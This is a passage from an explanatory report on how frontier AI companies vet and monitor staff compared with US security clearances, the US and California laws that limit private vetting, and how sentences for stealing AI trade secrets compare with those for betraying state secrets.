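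Employees can also raise warnings. Anthropic planned an insider threat program that would encourage staff to report risks. On its transparency pages, Anthropic (2026) also describes three channels for reporting AI safety concerns, one of them anonymous. These channels are mainly for problems with the company's models and policies. Employees with security clearances have a wider duty to report on colleagues and on themselves.

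### Former intelligence officers

The companies are also hiring people who used to work in the clearance system. In another Reuters article from November 2026, published in The Straits Times as *Help wanted*, the workforce research firm Revelio Labs called counterintelligence hiring a new phenomenon at frontier AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have all advertised more explicit counterintelligence roles in the past couple of years. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. At the Pentagon's rates, $200,000 would cover about 32 Top Secret investigations, though AI companies cannot order them.

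Some AI companies have recruited well-known former intelligence officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), on its board in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Directors and advisers can influence a company's priorities, but they do not investigate its engineers, so job advertisements are better evidence of everyday practice. OpenAI advertised for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic advertised for an engineer to track sophisticated adversaries.

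OpenAI's 2024 advertisement included running education programs for staff, and Anthropic planned to teach employees about insider risk, but neither description includes the content of the lessons. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters that she teaches executives to recognize approaches that look like chance meetings at a gym or coffee shop. The same advice could help engineers, but their company would still depend on them to report such meetings. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, pointed out that security teams cannot veto what executives do in their private lives.

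### Contractors

AI companies also depend on outside workers, who rate a model's answers or write examples for it to learn from. According to the blog's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, there were roughly 50,000 such workers, and only the vendors had vetted them. From May 2025 to April 2026, they had access to Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous answers about biology. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The workers had no access to the models' weights, so the risk was misuse rather than loss of the models.

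In a smaller incident in April 2026, according to the same review, workers at outside data-labeling firms deliberately exploited a weakness in a collection platform and got a key to several Anthropic models. One was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public and which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of finding out and said that nobody had reached the model weights or customer data.

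Anthropic requires vendors that handle its data or infrastructure to have a documented security program, independent audits and recognized certifications. This leaves the vendor to decide how closely to examine each worker, whereas the government decides that for classified work.

### Leaving

When cleared employees leave, a security officer normally debriefs them and reminds them that their duty of secrecy continues. AI companies can close a departing engineer's accounts and rely on the confidentiality clause in the contract. Temporary permissions leave less to revoke, because access to the model weights expires after each use. Exit interviews and checks on what people downloaded in their final weeks are common at large technology companies, but neither appears in Anthropic's lists of security measures.

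When employees leave an AI company, its research insights are most at risk. In 2025, Wilkins wrote, Meta was recruiting heavily from OpenAI and reportedly offered some developers nine-figure signing bonuses. Recruits could leave every file behind and still know which approaches had worked.

### Company practice beside a clearance

The table below covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. "Documented" means the company has described the practice itself, and "reported" means the evidence comes from the press. "Unknown" means the practice may well exist, but the evidence does not confirm or rule it out.

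| Clearance function | Closest company practice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Screening before access | A background check, probably of the ordinary kind | Unknown in scope and criteria |
| Need to know | Second-person approval for weights at Anthropic; closed projects at OpenAI | Documented at Anthropic; reported at OpenAI, which confirms that it restricts sensitive work |
| Continuing checks | Monitoring of activity on company systems | Documented; checks on life outside work are unknown |
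| Reporting one's own travel, relationships and finances | No clear equivalent | Unknown |
| Reporting colleagues | Encouragement to report risks at Anthropic | Documented as a plan; whether staff must report is unknown |
| Removal on suspicion | Internal investigations and dismissal at OpenAI | Investigations documented; the evidence needed to suspend someone's access is unknown |
| Criminal liability acknowledged in writing | A confidentiality contract | Unknown whether it explains criminal penalties |
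| Debriefing on departure | Closing accounts and reminding people of their contracts | Unknown |

AI companies have a reason to keep some details of their vetting private. Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its defenses, and a spy who knew what a company checked could prepare for it. But the US government publishes all thirteen criteria for granting a clearance, along with the questions on the form applicants fill out. An AI company could also publish its criteria and questions while keeping its detection methods secret, or it could let an outside auditor examine how it vets people and publish only the conclusions.

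## What may a private employer not do when vetting staff?

An AI company that copied the whole clearance process would break several laws. It could not give applicants a polygraph, for example, or reject a permanent resident for not being a citizen. Most of these laws have exceptions for checks that the government runs or requires, but they give a company much less freedom when it chooses to vet staff on its own.

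California's rules matter especially because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes.

### Lie detectors

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* in the U.S. Code makes it illegal for nearly all private employers to require, request or even suggest a lie detector test. They also may not ask about earlier results, so a company hiring a former NSA analyst cannot ask how the analyst did on the agency's polygraph. The ban protects applicants as well as employees, and they cannot waive it in an employment contract. It also covers voice stress analyzers and similar devices for judging honesty, which might include software marketed as detecting lies in video interviews.

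The ban does not apply to the federal government. Under the regulations in the eCFR, the government may test any employee of a Defense Department contractor for counterintelligence purposes, but the contractor may not run the test itself. That wording seems to include uncleared engineers at AI companies with Pentagon contracts, though it does not require anyone to take a test.

Private employers can request a polygraph while investigating a specific loss, which under the regulations includes the theft of trade secrets. If someone copied an AI company's training code, the company could ask an engineer to take a test only if the engineer had access to the code and the company had a reasonable suspicion that they were involved, which usually requires more than access. The company must explain its suspicion in writing at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends, and it may not fire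 the engineer over the result, or for refusing the test, without other evidence. Employers may not test staff at random to find out whether anyone has been stealing.

Congress also let some security firms and drug manufacturers polygraph applicants for certain jobs. It made no exemption for companies with valuable trade secrets, so an AI company cannot use polygraphs in hiring.

### Reports from screening firms

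The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies when an employer gets a report from an outside firm on someone's finances, character, reputation or way of life. The employer must first tell the person, in a separate document, that it plans to get one and obtain their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. Federal agencies can sometimes withhold the copy in a national security investigation, but private employers cannot.

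California's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* (ICRAA) adds stricter rules for reports by outside firms on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living", which would include most of what a clearance investigator looks for. Under the act's current text, in *Civil Code section 1786.16*, the employer must name the screening firm, describe the nature and scope of the investigation and get written authorization. It must also provide a box the person can tick to receive a copy of the report within three business days. In most of the country, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to California employment rules, people have no right to a copy unless the employer acts against them.

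ICRAA also limits the contents of a report:

- The screening firm generally may not report bankruptcies more than ten years old or other damaging information more than seven years old. There is an exception if a government regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for it.
- It may not report a damaging claim from a neighbor or friend unless it has tried to confirm the claim with another source, or the person it interviewed is the best possible source.
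- If the subject disputes something, the firm must normally reinvestigate within 30 days and delete anything it cannot verify.

If an employer or screening firm violates a person's rights, that person can recover their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater. The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions.

California law also makes repeated checks harder. The California Legislature (2019) noted in a bill that federal law lets an employer get permission for reports at any time during employment, and that ICRAA works "somewhat differently". A company that wanted to imitate continuous vetting would be wise to get a new authorization for every report.

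California bars most employers from using credit reports, but Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) lists eight categories of exceptions. One is for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would probably cover an engineer who works with model weights. The employer must tell the applicant in writing which exception it is relying on.

### Citizenship and national origin

Clearances are normally open only to citizens, but the Immigration and Nationality Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2020), generally bars private employers with more than three staff from hiring or firing people based on citizenship. The Act protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and most permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. The Act does not protect people on work visas from citizenship discrimination,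 but they may be able to sue under Section 1981, an older civil rights law.

An employer may require citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it. The Justice Department (2019) describes such jobs as "rare". Export rules on foreign staff do not justify a citizens-only policy, because they treat permanent residents and protected refugees like citizens. A company may also prefer a citizen over an equally qualified noncitizen, but this is probably of little use when choosing between specialized researchers.

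The government accused Facebook of breaking this law by reserving some jobs for visa holders, and the company settled for $14 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* (2022).

National origin is different from citizenship, since an American citizen may have been born in Iran or have Chinese parents. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from using national origin in hiring, firing or setting the conditions of a job. An employer breaks the law if national origin was a motivating factor in such a decision, even if the employer had other reasons. A rule that applies to everyone can also be illegal if it excludes far more people of one origin than another, unless the employer shows that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business.

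An AI company could argue that it needs to ask staff about foreign influence to protect its model weights. The argument may well succeed for the few engineers who can copy the weights. It would be weaker for a recruiter or an accountant, and weaker still if the company had refused an alternative that met its needs and excluded fewer people.

Title VII has a national security exception, but it applies only when someone fails to meet a requirement under a security program established by statute or executive order. In *Toy v. Holder*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the exception to a woman who had lost access to a government building and alleged sex discrimination. An AI company's own security policy would not qualify, however serious the threat. If Congress required vetting at AI companies, the exception could apply to them.

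### Criminal records and private life

California's Fair Chance Act generally prevents employers from asking about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. An employer that wants to withdraw the offer because of a conviction must consider how the conviction relates to the job, notify the applicant and allow at least five business days for a reply. Employers generally may not consider an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, while a clearance adjudicator can look at the conduct behind it. CalChamber's *Obtaining a Background Check and Investigation by Employers* warns that the rules on criminal history also apply to checks companies run themselves.

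The state has no general ban on considering what people do in their free time, though some descriptions of its Labor Code imply one. Courts have mostly read those provisions as protecting rights that employees already have. More specific rules restrict several topics on the SF-86 or in wider security checks:

- Employers may not control or punish employees' political activities.
- They generally may not ask about past cannabis use, except for jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance.
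- They may not demand access to personal social media, except in some investigations of misconduct.
- Under federal disability law, they may not ask about mental health conditions before making a job offer.

### What a company cannot find out

Even when the law allows a question, a private employer can do little to check the answer. It cannot search the files of intelligence agencies, and it generally needs specific legal authority to run an applicant's fingerprints through the FBI. Former colleagues and neighbors can refuse to talk.

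Applicants also have less reason to tell a private employer the truth. A deliberate lie on the SF-86, the federal security clearance questionnaire, can bring up to five years in prison. Someone who lies to a private employer can lose the job, but the lie is usually not a crime unless it is part of a fraud.

In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Tom Lyons, who spent his career at the CIA, gave the example of a technology company that has no way of knowing a new employee is drawing a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. Lyons proposed that the government designate such programs and make it a crime to knowingly accept money from them, partly to give companies grounds for dismissal. But companies can usually already fire someone for hiding such a job. They mostly lack the information needed to discover it, which a published list of programs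 would only partly provide.

### The dispute over disclosure

Lyons co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies defend themselves against economic espionage. He asked Congress to give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and to override state laws that hinder these checks. His main example was ICRAA, whose disclosure duties he argued in effect prevent the checks, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate."

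His concern is reasonable. If an applicant worked for a foreign intelligence service, a copy of the report could reveal what had given them away or reassure them that the investigators had missed the connection. The service could then prepare its next applicant better.

However, ICRAA does not prohibit foreign-influence checks, and Lyons's testimony omits important limits on ICRAA's disclosure duties. A screening firm can usually keep its human sources secret unless the applicant sues. An employer that orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing does not have to give them notice or a copy. ICRAA also does not cover most in-house investigations, although an employer that finds public records, such as a conviction or a court judgment, must normally share them.

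A large AI company that employs former intelligence officers could therefore do much of the vetting itself. But California's consumer privacy law has covered applicants and employees since 2023, and it may let them request some of the information the company collected. A startup that depends on an outside firm would find ICRAA harder to avoid.

People need to see these reports because the reports can be wrong. In *Connor v. First Student, Inc.* (2018), a case about background checks on school bus drivers, the California Supreme Court explained that ICRAA's authorization rule makes people aware of their right to a copy, so they can correct mistakes, dispute the findings and ask for a new investigation. Errors seem especially likely in foreign-influence checks. An investigator might find a paper from a Chinese military laboratory by someone who shares the applicant's name, and the applicant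 may be the only one able to point out that someone else wrote it.

Lyons's own testimony gives another reason to let people respond. He says researchers recruited through talent programs often do not know that the Chinese government is behind the organization sponsoring them, and he wants legislation to target the Chinese party-state rather than Chinese people. A secret report could treat an unwitting researcher and a willing agent the same way.

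This conflict seems to have received little attention at the hearing. IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing on Chinese IP* (2026) mentions Lyons's call for foreign-influence checks on federal contractors, but not his complaint about ICRAA.

Just Security's narrower proposal is for Congress to override the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar state laws only for defined, sensitive AI jobs. Alternatively, the government could hold the sensitive information itself and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would keep the evidence away from a possible spy, but an honest applicant would have trouble challenging a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it.

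The narrower proposal is better than a general exemption for technology companies, but neither would completely solve Lyons's problem. The FCRA is a federal law, so overriding state law would not change it. A company that rejected an applicant because of an outside firm's report would normally still have to give the applicant a copy first. Congress would have to amend the FCRA as well, and it could reduce the harm to rejected applicants by giving them at least a summary and an independent review.

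### An applicant with family abroad

Suppose a California AI company wants to hire a permanent resident whose parents and brother live in China. The job would give her access to model weights, so the company wants to know about her foreign contacts and finances. Asking her to fill out the relevant pages of the SF-86 would be legally risky. The table sorts the likely questions and checks by risk, though a court could disagree about the risky ones.

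| Question or check | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have another job, a grant or duties to another organization, including a foreign government? | Lawful if the company asks everyone in similar roles | It concerns conflicts of interest |
| Has anyone asked you to pass on an employer's confidential information? | Lawful on the same condition | It concerns conduct, not origin |
| Do you own part of a competitor or receive money from one? | Lawful on the same condition | It concerns a specific financial conflict |
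| A credit report | Probably lawful with the required notices and consent | The job involves access to trade secrets |
| Are you in regular contact with foreign officials or military researchers? | Somewhat risky | It is relevant to security but may affect some national groups more |
| Which of your relatives live abroad, and what are their citizenships? | Risky | The answers closely track national origin |
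| How much do you owe, and do you send money to your family? | Risky | It intrudes on privacy and may have little to do with the job |
| Where were your parents born? | Barred in practice | California restricts questions that indirectly express a preference about national origin, and this one says almost nothing about conduct |
| Extra questions only for applicants with Chinese names | Barred | It treats people differently because of their apparent origin |
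| A polygraph to check the answers | Barred | The company is not investigating a specific loss |

A barred question is still illegal if the employer hires an outside firm to ask it. ICRAA forbids screening firms from making inquiries that would violate equal employment law if the employer made them. The applicant could also ask for a copy of the firm's report.

The company also has to be careful about how it uses answers it obtained lawfully. If the applicant said she advised a Chinese AI laboratory for pay, the company could ask her to stop or decline to hire her, provided it would do the same to someone who advised a French one in comparable circumstances. If she mentioned only that her brother worked at a state university in Shanghai, rejecting her would be much harder to defend. Hiring her but keeping her away from the weights could also lead to a discrimination claim, because Title VII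 covers the conditions of a job as well as hiring.

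## How do the penalties for stealing AI secrets compare with those for betraying state secrets?

An engineer who steals an AI company's secrets for a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison on each charge, while an official who gives that government military secrets faces up to life in prison. Actual sentences can differ even more. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who stole files about the company's AI supercomputers, received just under one year in September 2026. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents in an online chat group, received 15 years in 2024.

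The usual difference is smaller than those two cases suggest. Sentences depend heavily on what prosecutors can prove. A Chinese intelligence officer got 20 years for trying to steal American trade secrets, while some people who leaked classified documents got less than five.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The person knowingly took a trade secret, meant someone other than the owner to profit from it, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | 10 years |
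| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The person knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years |
| Mishandling national defense information (18 U.S.C. 793) | In a typical leak case, the person willfully gave the information to someone not entitled to it, with reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years |
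| Giving national defense information to a foreign government (18 U.S.C. 794) | The person delivered it, or tried to, with intent or reason to believe it would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
| Disclosing communications intelligence (18 U.S.C. 798) | The person knowingly and willfully disclosed classified information about codes or intercepted communications | 10 years |
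| Disclosing Restricted Data (42 U.S.C. 2274) | The person disclosed protected nuclear information to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or 10 years if the person only had reason to believe it would have that effect |
| Export-control violation (50 U.S.C. 4819) | The person willfully exported a controlled item or technology without a required license | 20 years |
| Illegal interception (18 U.S.C. 2511) | The person intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to intercept private speech | 5 years |

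### Proving that a secret was a trade secret

Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and it has value because it is secret. A trade secret trial can therefore turn into an argument about the victim's security. Ding's lawyers argued on the first day of his trial that the documents he copied did not meet the legal definition (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026), but the jury disagreed.

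The measures a company takes to protect a trade secret have to be reasonable but not perfect, and passwords, confidentiality agreements and limits on access are usually strong evidence that they are reasonable. A defense lawyer could still use the complaints that OpenAI kept most of its code where any engineer could read it. The law does not require vetting for a trade secret, but vetting would give a company one more measure to cite.

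Prosecutors can avoid part of this argument by charging conspiracy. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer who had sent turbine designs to his nephew in China. The charge was conspiracy to commit economic espionage, so it was enough that Zheng believed the files were trade secrets.

The laws on state secrets also cover some conduct that trade secret law does not. A soldier who gives a classified document to a journalist can be guilty even if nobody profits, while an AI engineer who posted model weights online for ideological reasons could argue that he never meant anyone to profit. Under Section 793, people who lose defense information through gross negligence can get up to 10 years in prison. An AI researcher who carelessly leaves a laptop in a coffee shop commits no comparable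 crime, though he may lose his job.

### Proving that a foreign government would benefit

A person can commit economic espionage even if no foreign government requested the secret, paid for it or knew about the theft. Zheng argued that the word "espionage" implied a government operation. The Second Circuit rejected this, holding that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited and handled" by a foreign state.

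The benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic. It can also go to a "foreign instrumentality", which includes any organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. The court held that the jury could have counted Zheng's own start-ups as foreign instrumentalities, because he had sought money for them from Chinese local governments and kept officials informed of their progress.

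The espionage charges against Ding failed on the same element. The jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the ruling to a failure to prove that Ding was working for China. The law does not require such proof, as Chhabria himself had said when he refused to dismiss the case earlier, Courthouse News reported.

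The problem was that Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he planned to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. At a hearing covered in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors argued that he had the plan from the beginning and that his download of the same files in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

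The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of foreign benefit. Under the ruling, an engineer who copies an AI company's model weights first and looks for a buyer later may face only the lesser charge, even if the buyer is a foreign government. Prosecutors can appeal the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

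Prosecutors can sometimes choose a charge that involves neither a trade secret nor a foreign government. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced an interception charge against an OpenAI engineer over a recorder hidden in a conference room. Because the statute covers attempts, prosecutors may not have to show what the device recorded. But the maximum sentence is five years, though they could add more serious charges later.

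### What the sentencing guidelines recommend

Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, which are advisory. The guidelines assign each crime a number of levels, add or subtract levels for the circumstances, and convert the total into a range of months.

Trade secret theft falls under the same sentencing guideline as ordinary theft and fraud, and the largest factor is usually how much money the victim lost or the thief intended the victim to lose. The guideline for passing defense information to a foreign government does not depend on financial loss. It starts at offense level 42 if the information was Top Secret and 37 if it was not.

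Suppose an engineer steals one AI trade secret to benefit a foreign government, and the judge puts the loss at $1 million. Suppose also that a military analyst passes a Top Secret document to the same government. Neither has a criminal record, and juries convict both. The calculation under the 2025 manual is as follows.

| Step | AI trade secret | Top Secret document |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 6 | 42 |
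| Loss of $1 million | +14 | Not relevant |
| Benefit to a foreign government | +4 | Already included |
| No criminal record | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 22 | 40 |
| Recommended range | 41–51 months | 292–365 months |

The analyst's range is about seven times as long. Other adjustments could apply to either of them, such as an increase for abusing a position of trust or a reduction for pleading guilty.

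The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective November 1, 2026, raise the dollar thresholds to account for inflation. The 14-level increase used to begin at losses above $550,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News*. It now applies to losses between $750,000 and $2 million, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, so the loss in this example still adds 14 levels.

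The engineer's sentencing range depends heavily on the size of the loss, as the next table shows for a single count under the same assumptions. If the secret goes to a foreign company with no government link, the increase in offense level is two instead of four. A theft meant to benefit a foreign government also has a minimum offense level of 14 at that stage of the calculation, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

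| Loss | Secret sent to a foreign company | Secret stolen for a foreign government |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–6 months | 10–16 months |
| $1 million | 33–41 months | 41–51 months |
| $1 billion | 188–235 months, but the statute allows only 120 | 235–293 months, but the statute allows only 180 |

It is unclear which row would apply to stolen model weights. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and the guidelines let a judge estimate the loss from the cost of developing a secret. But the company still has the model after someone copies it, and may have lost nothing if the thief is caught before a competitor uses the copy.

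Judges have disagreed with prosecutors and probation officers about how to calculate the loss in several cases. Zheng's probation officers put it above $1.5 million, based on GE's research and other costs that he had avoided. The judge instead used the profits GE might have lost, $1,058,800, which lowered Zheng's offense level by two. His final sentencing range was 63 to 78 months, partly because he had used sophisticated methods, including hiding encrypted files inside a photo of a sunrise. In a GlaxoSmithKline trade secrets case reproduced on FindLaw, everyone agreed that the drug company had suffered no actual loss, and the appeals court accepted the trial judge's finding that the thieves had not intended any.

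The same dispute largely explains why the two sides were so far apart in Ding's case. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the defense argued for a range of zero to six months, on the grounds that Google had lost nothing and prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to cause financial harm. Chhabria treated zero to six months as the standard range but found it too lenient and imposed 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

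### What people have actually received

The maximum sentences for separate counts can be added together. Ding faced up to 175 years on 14 counts after the jury's verdict, and up to 70 years after the partial acquittal. But judges normally let sentences for related counts run at the same time. They add them together mainly when the sentencing guideline range is higher than the maximum for any one count.

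| Person | Offense | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Company secrets** | | |
| Xu Yanjun, Chinese intelligence officer | Economic espionage and attempted theft of aviation secrets | 20 years (2022) |
| Dongfan Chung, Boeing engineer | Economic espionage for China | 15 years 8 months (2010) |
| Chenguang Gong, defense engineer | Theft of missile-detection secrets | 46 months |
| Xiaoqing Zheng, GE engineer | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | 24 months |
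| Anthony Levandowski, Google engineer | Theft of a self-driving car secret | 18 months (2020) |
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Theft of AI secrets | 12 months minus one day (2026) |
| Peter Kim, Broadcom engineer | Theft of trade secrets | 8 months |
| **State secrets** | | |
| Aldrich Ames, CIA officer | Espionage for the Soviet Union and Russia | Life (1994) |
| Jonathan Toebbe, Navy engineer | Conspiracy to disclose Restricted Data on submarines | Over 19 years (2022) |
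| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guardsman | Posting defense information online | 15 years (2024) |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | Leaking one report to the press | 5 years 3 months (2018) |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst | Leaking documents about drone strikes | 45 months (2021) |

These well-known cases are not a representative sample, but the sentences in the two groups clearly overlap. Gong, who stole technology designed to detect missile launches, received a sentence one month longer than that of Hale, who leaked classified documents. The Justice Department said Gong transferred more than 3,600 files.

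Xu's 20-year sentence is the best evidence that the law can punish trade secret theft severely. No single count against him carried more than 15 years, so the judge must have added sentences together. However, Xu was a professional spy who recruited company employees, and most of the insiders in the table received far shorter sentences. Xu also served only a small part of his sentence before the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* reports Levandowski's sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he went to prison.

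The penalties differ most for people who did not work for a foreign intelligence service. Teixeira, who shared state secrets mostly to impress his online friends, got 15 years. Zheng got two years, well below his guideline range, even though he intended to benefit a foreign government.

### Penalties before any theft

Clearance holders can lose their access on suspicion, or be prosecuted for lying on the security questionnaire, before they betray any secret. They can also go to prison for up to five years for knowingly taking classified papers home without authorization and keeping them there.

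Ding did not tell Google about his ties to two Chinese technology companies, according to prosecutors cited in Mint. The worst he normally risked for that alone was dismissal. If he had held a Top Secret clearance, he would usually have lost it for hiding his foreign business from the government, and he could also have been prosecuted for lying about it to an investigator.

Zheng was more open, at least at first. In January 2016, he told GE on a conflict-of-interest form that he and his brothers had set up a company in China to supply aircraft engine parts. GE replied ten months later that it saw no immediate conflict and warned him not to use its proprietary information. A clearance adjudicator would have treated the business as a possible source of foreign influence and could have ended his access because of it. GE could also have restricted his access, but no law required it to consider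 doing so.

### Could model weights count as national defense information?

If unreleased weights were national defense information, an engineer who sold them to a foreign government could face life in prison under Section 794. The Espionage Act leaves some room for this reading because it dates from 1917, before the modern classification system, and most of its provisions do not mention classification. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, as covering the armed forces and related activities of national preparedness. A model that could find weaknesses in military networks might seem to qualify.

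Later courts have narrowed the term, generally requiring that the information be closely held. Several have asked whether the government itself tried to keep it secret. A company's commercial model would probably fail that test, even if the company guarded it well. A defendant could also argue that he had no fair warning. Classified documents are marked as classified, while an AI company sells access to its models and calls the weights confidential business property.

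An Espionage Act case would be stronger if the stolen model had been built under a Pentagon contract or trained on classified data. A conviction under the act for stealing ordinary commercial weights seems unlikely unless Congress amends it.

Export law would be a simpler way to get a long sentence. Its 20-year maximum is higher than the one for economic espionage, and prosecutors would have to show only that someone willfully sent controlled technology abroad without a required license, not that a foreign government benefited. Technical information for making advanced AI chips is already controlled. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Without such a control, prosecutors would have to show that sending the weights required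 a license for another reason, such as a restriction on the recipient.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 covers both trade secrets and state secrets. Section 2 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain, copy or disclose a trade secret without authorization for a foreign power. The maximum sentence is close to the American one for economic espionage, but the elements of the crime differ in ways that would matter to an AI company.

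The American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to guard it. The British law covers information that people could reasonably expect to be protected, whether or not it was, so a company's weak security would help the defense less in Britain. British prosecutors can also succeed by showing that the defendant ought to have known he was acting for a foreign power, or that he intended to benefit one. But a defendant who merely knows that his theft will benefit a foreign government can be guilty under the American law, while that knowledge alone may not be enough under the British law.

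Section 1 of the Act could be more important for AI. It carries a life sentence for obtaining or disclosing "protected information" for a foreign power. The person must have a purpose that they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. Information can be protected if access to it is restricted to safeguard those interests, or if it would be reasonable to expect such a restriction. The definition does not require the government to own the information. An engineer who gave a foreign state the unreleased weights of a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, might therefore face life in prison under British law. An American engineer who did the same with OpenAI's weights would most likely face 15 years per count.

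British law is weaker when no foreign power is involved. It has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, and an English court held in *Oxford v Moss* (1979) that confidential information is not property that a person can steal. A company whose engineer took its methods to a domestic rival would have to rely mainly on a civil suit.

### Would longer sentences deter theft?

Congress could reduce the gap by raising the maximum sentence for trade secret theft, but research on ordinary crime gives little reason to expect that this would deter many more thefts. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that people respond to the likelihood of being caught than to increases in already long sentences. The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion in 2014.

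Longer sentences seem to deter some people. In a 2007 study of California's three-strikes law, the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with similar people who had one. The threat of 25 years to life reduced arrests in the first group by about a fifth.

None of this research concerned spies or AI engineers. An engineer with a high salary and a promising career has a lot to lose and time to weigh the risk, so a likely prison term of several years might deter him more than one of a few months. Someone who acts out of ideology, or because relatives abroad have been threatened, may hardly consider the sentence, and a thief who plans to leave the country may not expect to serve it.

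Ding's lawyers argued that the publicity and the end of his career would already deter others. He could also be deported. Chhabria said a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow", whether he considered deterrence or the seriousness of the offense.

If the research applies here, raising the recommended range for a typical theft would probably deter more theft than raising a maximum sentence that judges rarely approach. Better detection would probably deter more than either. The FBI came across Zheng by chance, during an unrelated investigation in Cincinnati, and GE installed monitoring software on his computer only after the FBI contacted the company. The software recorded him encrypting files about three weeks later.

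Prison sentences also do little to discourage the foreign companies that receive stolen secrets. Zheng's nephew, charged as his co-conspirator, lives in China and was never arrested. The government has other tools for such cases, including the sanctions it imposed in October 2026 on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

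## What can go wrong when insiders are not vetted?

In the two best-documented insider cases at American AI companies, both engineers had the kind of foreign ties that clearance holders must report. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's trade secrets. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of hiding a recorder in a conference room at OpenAI, and he has pleaded not guilty. Neither man could normally have held a clearance, because both were permanent residents rather than citizens.

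There may be many more cases, because a company has no general duty to announce that an employee stole from it and may never notice a careful thief. Nobody can infer from two cases how often foreign-born engineers steal, or whether they steal more often than anyone else.

### Linwei Ding at Google

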